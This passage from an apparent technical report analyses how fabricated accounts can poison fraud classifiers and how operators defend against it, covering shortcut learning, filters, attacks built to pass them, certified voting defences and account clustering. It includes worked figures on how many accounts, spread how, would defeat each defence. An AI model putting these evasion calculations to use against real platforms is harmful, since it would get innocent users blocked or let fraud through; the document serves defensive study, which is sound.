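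Suppose a platform labels an account as fraud when it exceeds a fixed number of friend requests, and the classifier uses the request count as a feature. Every fabricated account labeled as fraud has a high count and most genuine users of the phrase do not, so the model can reproduce the labels without the phrase. But if reviewers label accounts after reading messages that the classifier does not process, the phrase may be the best predictor available to the model.

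Operators can't close this gap just by adding features, because much of the evidence arrives after the classifier has to score an account. A model that screens new accounts can't use a card dispute that comes two months later. If the operator included disputes as a training feature, the model would rely on a column that is always empty for new accounts. Details available at registration, such as the device and payment method, can narrow the gap.

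Screening off can also defeat false-negative poisoning. In the dilution example, 1,000 accounts share a fraud signal, and the attacker adds 17,000 harmless-looking accounts with the same signal to lower its fraud rate from 90 to 5 per cent. If the original accounts all sent messages and the added ones never do, a tree can separate the two groups and still estimate a 90 per cent fraud rate for active accounts with the signal. To prevent this, the attacker has to make the added accounts as active as the fraudulent ones, which takes more work and gives the operator more chances to notice them.

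### How training divides credit

Even if the data contain a feature that screens off the phrase, the phrase may keep some weight, depending on how the operator trains the model. Two common methods add a penalty for large weights to the total error that training minimises, which helps when data are limited. Ridge adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w_i^2$ and lasso adds $\lambda\sum |w_i|$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows logistic regression fitted to the accounts in the device-flag example.

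| Penalty | Weight of phrase | Weight of flag | Score of genuine phrase users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Grows without limit | 1% |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.3 | 6.6 | 3.7% |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 100$ | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.5% |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 9.9 | 1% |

Ridge spreads the credit because it penalises the sum of squared weights. A single weight of 4 adds 16 to that sum, whereas two weights of 2 add only 8. The phrase's share of the credit raises the scores of genuine users who use it. The stronger penalty splits the credit almost equally, but it also shrinks the weights so much that even the fabricated accounts score only about 19 per cent.

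Lasso's penalty is the same for one weight of 4 as for two weights of 2, so splitting the weight between the two features does not lower the penalty, and lasso leaves the phrase at zero. It can do this only because the 200 genuine users have the phrase without the flag, which shows that the phrase is harmless on its own. If every account with the phrase also had the flag, the two features would be indistinguishable in the data, and lasso might choose either.

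Stopping training early has an effect similar to ridge. Logistic regression usually learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Suppose it starts by predicting 1 per cent for every account. There are then 194 more frauds than predicted among the accounts with the phrase, and 194 more among those with the flag, so the first step raises both weights by the same amount. The errors on genuine users lower the phrase's weight only in later steps, so stopping earlier leaves more undeserved weight on the phrase.

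Some methods hide features at random so that the model doesn't depend too much on any one of them. If each tree in a random forest received a random half of the features, about a quarter of the trees would have the phrase but not the flag. Those trees would score genuine users of the phrase at 50 per cent and the other trees would score them at about 1 per cent, so the forest's average would be about 13 per cent. Boosted trees can use random subsets too, but each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so later trees that have both features can undo much of the damage.

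None of these scores reaches 17 per cent, the highest threshold consistent with the earlier bank example, but they could still be enough to block a genuine user who already has a few mild warning signs.

### Simple features that crowd out better ones

Neural networks can favour a feature for reasons other than how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input.

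The researchers built artificial datasets from two hidden features. The core feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut feature agreed with it at most that often. They mixed both features into 100 input numbers and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its contribution, which is like repeating a feature or measuring it on a larger scale. They trained each model on 3,200 examples and tested it on 900 combinations of the two features. They measured shortcut bias as how much more the model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

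When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core feature, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias increased with network depth in a test where the shortcut agreed with the label 85 per cent of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Networks with nonlinear units also had a larger bias than linear networks trained on the same data.

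Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. A very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. The measure of similarity, called the kernel, depends on the network's design. They calculated how sensitive the predictions are to each feature's availability. In a linear network, the sensitivity is the same for both features. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative inputs into zero, it is greater for the feature with the larger value of

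$$a \times \mu$$

where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. If two features predict equally well, the more available one therefore always has the advantage. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, assumes little variation within each class, and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

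An attacker might increase a phrase's availability by putting it in profiles, messages and usernames, if the platform turned each into a separate feature. The findings apply less directly to the boosted trees that banks use. A tree depends only on the order of a feature's values, so increasing the feature's scale has no effect. But if several features contain the phrase, a random subset of features is more likely to include one of them.

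*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a neural network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for training on small batches of data. The label the network has to learn depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). Fraud would follow this pattern if it happened only when a card's country differed from the delivery country, with neither country suspicious on its own. A third feature is irrelevant to the label but agrees with it in most examples.

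LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the irrelevant feature first, and exponentially fast. Once this shortcut lets the network classify most examples correctly, those examples contribute little error, so little remains to make the network learn the XOR pattern. After about as much training as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, the network is almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't.

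The proof assumes fresh examples at every step, no errors in the labels, small initial weights, a small learning rate and large batches. It also requires an extremely strong shortcut. With $d$ features, the share of examples that contradict the shortcut has to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. When that share stayed constant and was large enough, simulations suggested that the network eventually learned XOR, though it kept the shortcut as well. In a simplified analysis of a single unit, the XOR signal grew at a rate of

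$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the share of exceptions. By this formula, the signal grows more than four times as fast with 10 per cent exceptions as with 1 per cent.

The poisoned phrase in the worked example is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Only 0.04 per cent of accounts use it, and half of those are legitimate. The result is more relevant to when an operator should stop training. If the operator stops early, the network may have learned to penalise the phrase but not yet the combination of features that would separate fabricated accounts from genuine ones.

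### Whether nonlinear models are to blame

A linear model also learns associations, so an operator can't rely on one to avoid shortcuts. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested logistic regression on artificial data in which one feature was enough to classify every example correctly. Another feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and 1,024 more were noise. Logistic regression gave the unreliable feature substantial weight until it had thousands of training examples. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, but they used 3,200 examples and only 100 inputs. The results may differ because linear models resist shortcuts only when they have plenty of data for each feature.

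Linear models can also harm more innocent people than trees do. Suppose that 2,000 ordinary accounts without the phrase also run on emulators, and that 1 per cent of them are fraudulent. Neither the phrase nor the emulator flag is suspicious on its own, but the combination identifies the fabricated accounts. A tree can isolate the combination and leave everyone else's estimated fraud risk at 1 per cent. Logistic regression must add a fixed amount for each feature. With no penalty on the weights, its best fit estimates the risk at 68 per cent for the fabricated accounts, 4 per cent for the ordinary emulator users and 33 per cent for the genuine users of the phrase.

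A tree's ability to isolate combinations of features can help an attacker too. To block only people in one city who use a certain phrase, the attacker could give the fabricated accounts both features. A tree might then confine the damage to that group, which would make the attack harder to notice.

In the bank simulation by Paladini and colleagues, the random forest lost less money than the linear models, but XGBoost, which is also nonlinear, sometimes lost more than logistic regression, so these results don't support a simple rule either. An operator can also restrict a nonlinear model, for instance with monotonic constraints, which allow an increase in a feature to move the score in only one direction.

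### Looking for stable relationships

Several proposed remedies try to make models favour causes. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a model on data from several environments, such as different countries or months, and penalises it unless the same decision rule works best in all of them. The idea is that causal relationships hold everywhere, while accidental ones vary. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) describes a related method that looks for a set of features $S$ for which the probability of the target $T$ is the same in every pair of environments $i$ and $j$:

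$$P_i(T \mid S) = P_j(T \mid S)$$

This could expose a careless attack. If all 196 fabricated accounts joined in the same month, the phrase's fraud rate would jump in that month alone, and the method would discount the phrase. But an attacker could spread the accounts across regions. If each of four regions had 50 genuine users, adding 49 fabricated accounts to each would raise the phrase's fraud rate to about 50 per cent everywhere, and the phrase would look stable. The method might also discard some real signs of fraud that are still useful, because those signs change as fraudsters adapt.

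Evidence from ordinary, unpoisoned data is mixed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares invariant risk minimization with other methods on Wilds, a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in realistic ways. Most existing methods did about as well as standard training, though the paper's own method beat standard training on almost all the datasets. The tabular results in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) are slightly more encouraging. A rule-based method that looked for stable relationships found more causal features than its ordinary counterpart on four of six datasets, and the same number on one. None of these tests included an attacker who chose how to distribute examples among the environments.

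### Changing the training examples

An operator could instead break the link between the phrase and fraud by adding counterfactual examples, which are altered copies of real ones. In the worked example, the operator would have to add the phrase to copies of other accounts and keep their labels. Doing this for 10,000 randomly chosen accounts would lower the fraud rate among accounts with the phrase to 2.9 per cent. Deleting the phrase from copies of the 396 accounts that use it would not be enough, because half of the accounts with the phrase would still be fraudulent. Removing the phrase from the features would have much the same effect as adding the 10,000 copies, with less work, but the operator has to know which phrase to treat in either case.

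Other methods don't need that knowledge. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. The assumption is that those examples often come from small groups for which a shortcut fails, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

Poisoned examples can also be hard to learn. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1 per cent of a set of bird photographs with a backdoor. Just Train Twice selected 98.5 per cent of the poisoned photographs for extra copies, compared with 94.6 per cent of those from the smallest genuine group. Across the attacks they tested, methods of this kind raised the attacker's success rate, in the most extreme case from zero to over 97 per cent. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, the size of a model's errors cannot distinguish poisoned examples from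 members of a genuine minority.

Fabricated accounts could gain influence in the same way. If the first model missed all 198 fraudulent accounts with the rare phrase, and the operator counted each of them ten times in the second round, the phrase's fraud rate would rise from 50 to 91 per cent.

### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers estimate the probability of a label directly from the features. A generative classifier first learns what the examples in each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate which class a new example belongs to. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts, because it has to model all the features rather than only a few that predict the label.

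Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers on five image and text benchmarks. On bird photographs, accuracy for the group that the model classified worst rose from 32.2 per cent with standard training to 79.4 per cent with a generative classifier. When the task was to identify toxic online comments, it rose from 53.3 to 61.4 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6 to 79.8 per cent, a trade-off that a bank might not accept. The researchers also say that these classifiers currently need too much computation to be practical.

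Generative classifiers may be a poor match for fraud, where even the best features are noisy. When Li and colleagues made the reliable feature in their artificial data noisier, a simple generative classifier did consistently worse than logistic regression. A generative model also has to learn how features occur together. In the device-flag example, 1.94 per cent of fraudulent accounts use the phrase, compared with 0.02 per cent of legitimate ones. Naive Bayes, a generative method that treats features as independent within each class, would multiply the odds of fraud by 97 for any account with the phrase. Genuine users who use the phrase would then get a fraud probability of about 50 per cent, even though the phrase adds no information about fraud once the flag is known.

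### Auditing a model for shortcuts

An audit can look for shortcuts after training. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test a computer can run. The system checks which patterns are associated with a label, then repeats the check on separate data. For the patterns that remain, another language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. If the classifier's predictions consistently move away from the associated label, the audit counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

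One audit examined BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It selected ten patterns, such as negation and shared words, and confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten in the training data, but neither model relied on it. A model may therefore ignore even a strong association in its training data, so an operator who finds a suspicious phrase should also test how the score changes when the phrase is removed.

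Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to correct a classifier of toxic comments. Such classifiers can mistake mentions of a demographic group for abuse. They retrained only the last stage of the model, on a sample balanced by pattern and label. BERT's accuracy for its worst group rose from 59 to 72 per cent, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91 per cent. An operator would want a similar repair for a poisoned phrase, though nobody had planted the associations in this data.

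Finding a rare phrase could be harder. The researchers searched samples of 5,000 examples. In the worked example, a random sample of that size would contain about two accounts with the phrase, which is too few to stand out. If half the sample were fraudulent, it would contain about 50 accounts with the phrase, nearly all fraudulent. The audit also can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a test on the input, such as a general style of writing. Removing a pattern may change other things about the text, so the measured effect can overstate the pattern's contribution. Confirming a shortcut shows that the score depends on the phrase, but not whether an attacker caused the dependence or whether it is justified.

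### What strategic classification adds

The strongest theoretical case for causal modelling comes from research on people who change their behaviour to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the decision but not the outcome the decision is meant to predict, from improvement, which changes both. Its example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers are simply more likely to contribute, others can game the rule by contributing without becoming better engineers.

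Miller and colleagues proved that designing classifiers that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure linking the features to the outcome. Leaving out non-causal features doesn't fully solve the problem and isn't always necessary. A rule based on a non-causal feature can still encourage improvement if changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a learning algorithm for cases where people's responses can change the true outcome, and uses a simple causal graph to separate causal features from merely correlated ones.

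Both papers study people adapting to a decision rule, not attackers changing the data the rule is learned from, so the proof doesn't show that defending against poisoning requires a full causal model. To protect genuine users, an operator has to judge how easily someone could add or drop each feature without changing what they intend to do. People who know the platform can often judge this for a phrase or a payment history without working out what causes fraud.

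## Whether cleaning the data or robust training works

An operator who doesn't know which phrase an attacker has targeted can still try general statistical defences. Some remove suspicious examples before training, and others change the training so that a few bad examples have little effect. Both can stop crude attacks, but they are less effective against fabricated accounts that behave like ordinary customers or scammers.

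### Removing unusual examples

Outlier filtering assumes that an example has to be unusual to change a model much. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues built filters from trusted examples that someone had checked. For each label, a typical filter measures how far the trusted examples lie from their neighbours and sets a cutoff above, say, 99 per cent of those distances. It then discards any new example that lies further than the cutoff from the trusted examples with the same label.

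The researchers tested the filters on linear classifiers, against an attacker who knew the model and the training data and picked the most damaging examples. On a collection of emails, poisoned examples equal to 20 per cent of the training data raised the error rate from 11.2 to 19.5 per cent. With a filter, it stayed between 11 and 14 per cent. On images of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate from 3.7 to 39.1 per cent, and the best filters held it to about 7 per cent.

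The poisoned data was easy for these filters to detect because the attacker made no attempt to make it look normal. Paudice and colleagues also tried switching the labels of randomly chosen emails, which left the emails looking ordinary. Without a filter, this did slightly less damage, giving an error rate of 18.0 per cent, but the filter could only reduce it to 14.9 per cent. The experiment also favoured the operator by providing 200 trusted emails alongside the 200 for training. An operator with that much trusted data could train on it directly and ignore the rest.

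Fabricated accounts are more like the emails with switched labels. In false-positive poisoning, they are real scam accounts, so they look like other accounts labelled as fraud. The target phrase is only one feature among dozens or thousands and may add little to their distance from those other accounts. In false-negative poisoning, the fabricated accounts imitate quiet customers, who are common on a platform.

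A filter could even help the attacker, because genuine users of a rare phrase are also unusual and may be removed. In the worked example, 198 legitimate and 198 fraudulent accounts use the phrase after the attack. If a filter removed half of the legitimate accounts and none of the fraudulent ones, the phrase's fraud rate would rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

Nelson and colleagues, who devised the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, proposed measuring each training example's effect on the classifier's performance and rejecting those that make it less accurate. Paudice and colleagues describe this method as effective against some attacks but very slow, because the operator must retrain the model for every example. It can also overfit if there are few examples relative to the number of features.

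The method suits the dictionary attack, in which a single email could do noticeable harm. But adding one fabricated fraudulent account to the 200 that use the rare phrase raises the phrase's fraud rate only from 1 to 1.5 per cent, which is unlikely to change any decision. The harm comes from adding 196 of them, so the operator would have to work out which accounts belong together and test them as a group. Even then, a random test set of 10,000 accounts would contain only about two genuine users of the phrase, so wrongly flagging both would barely lower the model's measured accuracy.

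### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who plan for a filter. They tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of examples from each class. The filters looked for examples that were:

- far from the average of their class;
- far from that average along the line between the two class averages;
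- a poor fit to a preliminary model trained on all the data;
- hard to reconstruct from the main patterns in the data;
- far from their nearest neighbours.

The attacker could add examples equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, and the attack counted as a success only if it worked against every filter. Koh and colleagues used two main methods. The first was to pack the poisoned examples close together, so that they became one another's nearest neighbours. A model is also more likely to fit a cluster than a stray point. Clustering doesn't work against filters based on class averages, because a few examples barely move an average. The second method, used for those filters, was to calculate which examples the filter would accept and choose the most damaging.

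| Data | Error before the attack | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

For the Enron emails, 3 per cent was only about 124 added examples. The filters stopped all the earlier attacks the researchers tried, so filtering does work against attackers who don't plan for it. The researchers suspect that the two text collections were easier to poison because they have more features and their classes overlap more. Fraud data has overlapping classes too, but a large platform may have many more examples per feature than these collections did.

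The attacker in this study was much stronger than someone who can only open accounts. It chose the labels of the poisoned examples and knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When the operator used a different training method from the one the attacker had planned for, the attacks still got past most filters, but the filter based on a preliminary model greatly reduced the damage. The study tested only linear models. However, its attacks had to raise the error rate across the whole test set, which takes a much larger change to the model than an attack on the users of one phrase.

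Packing examples together also means creating near-identical accounts, which are easier for an operator to trace to one person, although Koh and colleagues note that small random differences would defeat a simple search for duplicates. Clustering also shouldn't fool a filter that measures distance only to trusted examples, as the filters of Paudice and colleagues did. To get past such a filter, an attacker would have to make the accounts resemble the trusted ones.

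Paladini and colleagues tested this kind of filter in banking against an attack they had simulated, as an alternative to their own countermeasure, and found no significant improvement. The attacker had modelled each theft on the victim's usual transfers, so the thefts did not stand out from legitimate activity.

### Training on artificial frauds

The countermeasure that Paladini and colleagues designed shows the detector imitation thefts before a real attacker sends any. Each time the bank retrains the detector, it goes through four steps:

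1. It trains a preliminary version of the detector.
2. It picks legitimate transfers at random and turns them into artificial frauds. Each keeps its original amount and time, but the bank changes details such as the receiving account, the internet address and the login session.
3. It runs the artificial frauds through the preliminary detector and keeps only those that the detector accepts as legitimate.
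4. It replaces the original transfers with these artificial frauds, labels them as fraud and trains the detector again.

The idea is that a thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and timing but has to send the money somewhere new, often from an unfamiliar connection. Training on the artificial frauds makes the detector give more weight to details that are hard to fake.

According to the paper's introduction, attackers with limited knowledge stole on average 32 to 96 per cent less when the countermeasure was used. The lower figure is doubtful, because the results section gives the same number, 31.89 per cent, as an increase in thefts from the active-learning system. The other detectors improved substantially. XGBoost stopped attackers with limited knowledge almost completely, and the random forest protected at least 95 per cent of victims. Against an attacker who knew everything, including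 the countermeasure, the reported reductions ranged from 18 to 84 per cent, again except for the active-learning system.

The downside was that false positives rose by 13 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. These appear to be relative increases, since the researchers ruled out settings that more than doubled the number of false positives. In the earlier bank example, where the model turned away 4,950 honest applicants, a 13 per cent increase would raise that number to about 5,600, and an 83 per cent increase would raise it to about 9,000.

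This defence works mainly by catching thefts before they enter the training data as legitimate transfers. It does little about poisoned examples already there, and Paladini and colleagues assume that the training data was clean before the attack began. They consider this realistic for a bank whose experts can inspect past transfers. The assumption would be harder to justify for a social network that has admitted new accounts automatically for years.

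It is also less clear what an artificial fraud should look like if the attacker creates the whole account. A thief who hijacks an account fails to match the owner's usual devices and payees, but a fabricated account has no earlier owner. The operator might instead copy legitimate accounts and give the copies the devices or payment details that mass-created accounts tend to share. If those details were also common among honest customers, false positives would rise further.

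The countermeasure does not protect against false-positive poisoning, and adding more fraud examples made from legitimate records could make the model even more likely to flag innocent people.

### Guarantees from a vote

All of these defences rely on guesses about what poisoned examples look like. A robustness certificate avoids this by proving that a given prediction can't change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples, whatever those examples are. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained certificates in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by splitting the training data among many models and combining their predictions by vote.

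The operator applies a hash function to each account, a fixed calculation that turns the account's data into a number. That number determines which part of the dataset the account goes into. It depends only on that account, so adding one account can't move any others. The operator then trains a separate model on each part. Each model classifies a new account as "fraud" or "legitimate", and the majority label is used. The method works with any type of model that always gives the same result when trained on the same data, such as boosted trees with a fixed random seed.

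One added account enters one part and can change one model, and therefore one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the winning side and gives one to the other, so the gap closes by two. If ties go to the winner, the number of added or removed accounts that a prediction is certain to survive is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{winner}} - n_{\text{loser}}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_{\text{winner}}$ and $n_{\text{loser}}$ are the votes on each side and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the platform in the worked example splits its million accounts into 1,000 parts, and an attacker adds the 196 fabricated accounts aimed at the rare phrase. The table shows the worst that could happen to three genuine users of the phrase whom the models would otherwise have judged legitimate.

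| Vote without the attack | Added accounts it is certain to survive | Worst case with 196 added accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 100 | 400 | 704 to 296, still legitimate |
| 700 to 300 | 200 | 504 to 496, still legitimate |
| 590 to 410 | 90 | 394 to 606, flagged as fraud |

The guarantee is therefore strongest for people with no other warning signs and weakest for those who already look slightly suspicious. It also covers removing accounts from the data, so the operator doesn't need a clean copy. If the models trained on the real, possibly poisoned data vote 900 to 100, removing any 400 accounts would not have changed the result. The operator still has to guess whether the data contains more than 400 fabricated accounts.

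The worst case assumes that every fabricated account changes a different model's vote. This is more likely than it sounds because the 200 genuine users of the phrase are spread over 1,000 parts, so about 82 per cent of the parts contain none of them. A fabricated account in one of those parts is that model's only evidence about the phrase. Jagielski and colleagues' proof that a few hundred poisoned examples can corrupt predictions for a small group applies to models that classify the group separately. Here, the poisoning usually doesn't change the result of the vote because the phrase is absent from most of the models' training data.

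### What the guarantee costs

Each of the 1,000 models trains on about 1,000 accounts, of which about ten are fraudulent. Ten examples are very few to learn from, especially if the classifier has thousands of features. A type of fraud with 200 known cases would be missing from most models' training data, so those models couldn't learn to recognise it.

In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the strength of the guarantee depended heavily on the task. For handwritten digits, which models can learn from few examples, they could guarantee at least half of the predictions against more than 500 added images. That number fell to 20 for German traffic signs and to nine for CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. Fraud detection is probably closer to the harder tasks, because frauds are rare and the data is noisy.

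A vote among 1,000 models can guarantee a prediction against at most 500 added accounts, and only if the vote is unanimous. To guarantee a prediction against the 17,000 accounts in the dilution example, the operator would need to split the training data into at least 34,000 parts. Each part would contain about 30 accounts, and most would contain no fraud. The method is even less practical against the 49,000 accounts aimed at the common phrase.

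Later work has improved the method, but the trade-off remains. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the best learning method needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones, ignoring constants. If this is right, splitting the data and voting is close to the best possible defence, provided that each model uses the method that learns from the fewest examples. It would also mean that if a fraud classifier needed at least 10,000 clean accounts to work well, it could tolerate only about 100 fabricated accounts among a million.

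According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't have worked without poisoning. It would therefore apply to false-negative poisoning that uses an invented phrase as the trigger.

Levine and Feizi's guarantee may fail on a real platform if one account affects the data of others. Facebook's classifier, for example, uses features calculated from an account's friends, so a fabricated account with 70 friends could change the features of all 70. Levine and Feizi count each altered example as one removal and one addition, so that account could cause 141 changes, including its own addition. With a vote of 900 to 100, the guarantee covers up to 400 changes, and three such accounts would exceed that limit. The same problem arises if the operator uses an earlier model's decisions as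 labels, because one poisoned model could then mislabel accounts in every part of the training data.

Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attacks that only change labels. Each model trains on all the accounts but the labels of only one part, so it has much more to learn from than under the general method. On CIFAR-10, this version guaranteed at least half of the predictions against more than 300 changed labels, compared with nine added images under the general method. It might suit a platform worried about false reports against real users. It gives no guarantee against fabricated accounts, because the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes nothing but labels.

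### Splitting the data by time

Wang and Feizi (2023) proposed guarantees based on when data arrives instead of how much of it an attacker controls. In a simple version, the operator trains one model on each of the last twelve months and takes a majority vote. An attack that lasts three months can change at most three votes, however many accounts it uses. A vote of ten to two for "legitimate" would become seven to five at worst, so the result would still be "legitimate".

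This deals with the volume problem that makes the hash-based method fail. All 49,000 accounts aimed at the common phrase would affect only one vote if they arrived in the same month. Each model would also have more training data, about 83,000 accounts and 830 frauds in the worked example.

A patient attacker could get around this defence by adding a few accounts every month. The rare-phrase attack would need about 16 a month for a year, which is unlikely to attract attention. The operator also has to date each account by when its behaviour and label entered the training data. If the operator used the registration date instead, an attacker with a stock of old, dormant accounts could affect many months at once.

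This kind of vote also responds slowly to new types of fraud. If a new scam appeared in January, only one of the twelve models would have been trained on examples of it by the end of the month, and a majority would not have been until July. Giving recent months more votes would speed this up but would also give a recent attack more influence.

### Limiting each account's influence

Operators can also keep a single model and limit how much any one example can change it. Koh and colleagues found that one way of doing this, penalising large weights more heavily, could make a model easier to poison. In their tests on the Enron emails with the filter based on distance from the class average, the error rate generally rose as the penalty increased. Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model can't fit both the poisoned and the clean examples, so it makes more mistakes on the clean ones.

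Another option is to correct for labels that may be wrong. Paudice and colleagues tried a method that assumes a certain rate of wrong labels and adjusts training to match. When they switched labels at random in the email collection, the model's average error was higher with this method than with no defence. In false-positive poisoning with fabricated accounts, the labels are accurate, so the method also has nothing to correct.

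Gradient clipping limits the damage more directly by capping how much each example can change the model's weights in one training step. This stops one extreme account from having an outsized effect, but the effects of 196 accounts that all shift the weights in the same direction still accumulate.

Differential privacy turns a limit of this kind into a guarantee. It was designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset, by ensuring that nobody can learn much about any one of them from the trained model. The operator typically clips each example's adjustment and then adds random noise. A number called $\varepsilon$ measures how much one example can affect the result, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. If an attacker adds $m$ accounts, then for any given person

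$$P(\text{flagged with the attack}) \le e^{m\varepsilon} \times P(\text{flagged without it})$$

The probabilities come from the random noise in training. Practical versions usually allow a small chance that the bound fails, which weakens the guarantee for large groups of accounts.

Suppose a genuine user of the rare phrase has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged without the attack. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one fabricated account could raise that chance to at most 2.7 per cent, but the bound for 196 accounts is far above 100 per cent, so it is useless. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 196 accounts could raise the chance to at most 7.1 per cent, but the bound would still be useless for the 49,000 accounts aimed at the common phrase.

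An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would require a lot of noise, and the limit applies to real cases too. If 196 real criminals started using a new scam that the model flagged 1 per cent of the time, training on all 196 cases could raise that rate to at most 7.1 per cent. The vote among 1,000 models has the same weakness, because a 900 to 100 vote for "legitimate" would also survive adding 196 real frauds. Neither method can suppress the effect of 196 fabricated accounts without also suppressing that of 196 real cases, unless the operator has other evidence to tell them apart, such as signs that one person runs all the fabricated accounts.

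## Limiting what fabricated accounts can teach

An operator who can tell that one person runs many accounts can give the whole group the weight of a single account before training. The operator can also delay or refuse an account's entry to the training data, prefer features that are expensive to fake, and restrict how the model uses each feature. The operator can do all of this without knowing which phrase an attacker has targeted.

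### Counting each operator once

An account cluster is a group of accounts that appear to have one operator because they share devices, payment methods or hours of activity. In the worked example, 196 fabricated accounts raise the fraud rate among accounts with the rare phrase from 1 to 50 per cent. Suppose the platform traces all 196 to five clusters and counts each cluster as one fraudulent account. The training data then contains 205 accounts with the phrase, seven of them fraudulent, a rate of 3.4 per cent.

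That result depends on finding nearly all the accounts, because the platform counts each one it misses separately.

| Fabricated accounts missed | Fraudulent examples added | Phrase's fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 25 | 12% |
| 98 | 103 | 35% |
| 157 | 162 | 45% |
| All 196 | 196 | 50% |

Catching half of the fabricated accounts barely helps. The platform could miss at most 33 of them if it is to keep the phrase below 17 per cent, the highest blocking threshold consistent with the earlier bank example.

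An attacker could respond by splitting the accounts into smaller groups. Thirty-nine groups would bring the phrase to 17 per cent even if the platform identified every group correctly. Extra accounts within a group would add nothing, so the attacker would have to spend money on separate devices and payment methods.

Clustering can also wrongly group honest users who share a household or a university network. If the platform merged the 200 genuine users of the phrase into 20 groups and counted each group once, the attacker's five clusters would raise the fraud rate to about 21 per cent. Grouping only the accounts labelled as fraud would avoid this, but an attacker could then add any number of quiet accounts labelled as legitimate.

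Counting a cluster once also discards information about real fraud, because a gang with 10,000 scam accounts would have no more effect on the model than a lone scammer. One compromise is to weight each cluster by the square root of its size. The five clusters in the example would then count as about 31 accounts in total, and the phrase's fraud rate would be 14 per cent.

Xu and colleagues describe experiments at Facebook with a similar method, which keeps only a sample of the accounts from each large attack. They were concerned about fairness, because if the fake accounts in one large attack all claimed to belong to the same demographic group, the classifier might learn to label most people in that group as abusive. False-positive poisoning causes this kind of error deliberately. Xu and colleagues give no results for the method but warn that it becomes resource-intensive and noisy as the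 operator tries to balance more groups.

### Deciding which accounts enter the training data

A waiting period based on activity instead of age would keep out dormant accounts, but it would stop few of the paid promoters that Wang and colleagues studied on Weibo. More than 75 per cent of the promoters' accounts had been active for at least a year, so a one-year wait would have admitted most of them. Customers often asked for established accounts with real friends, and many promoters used software to post harmless material between jobs.

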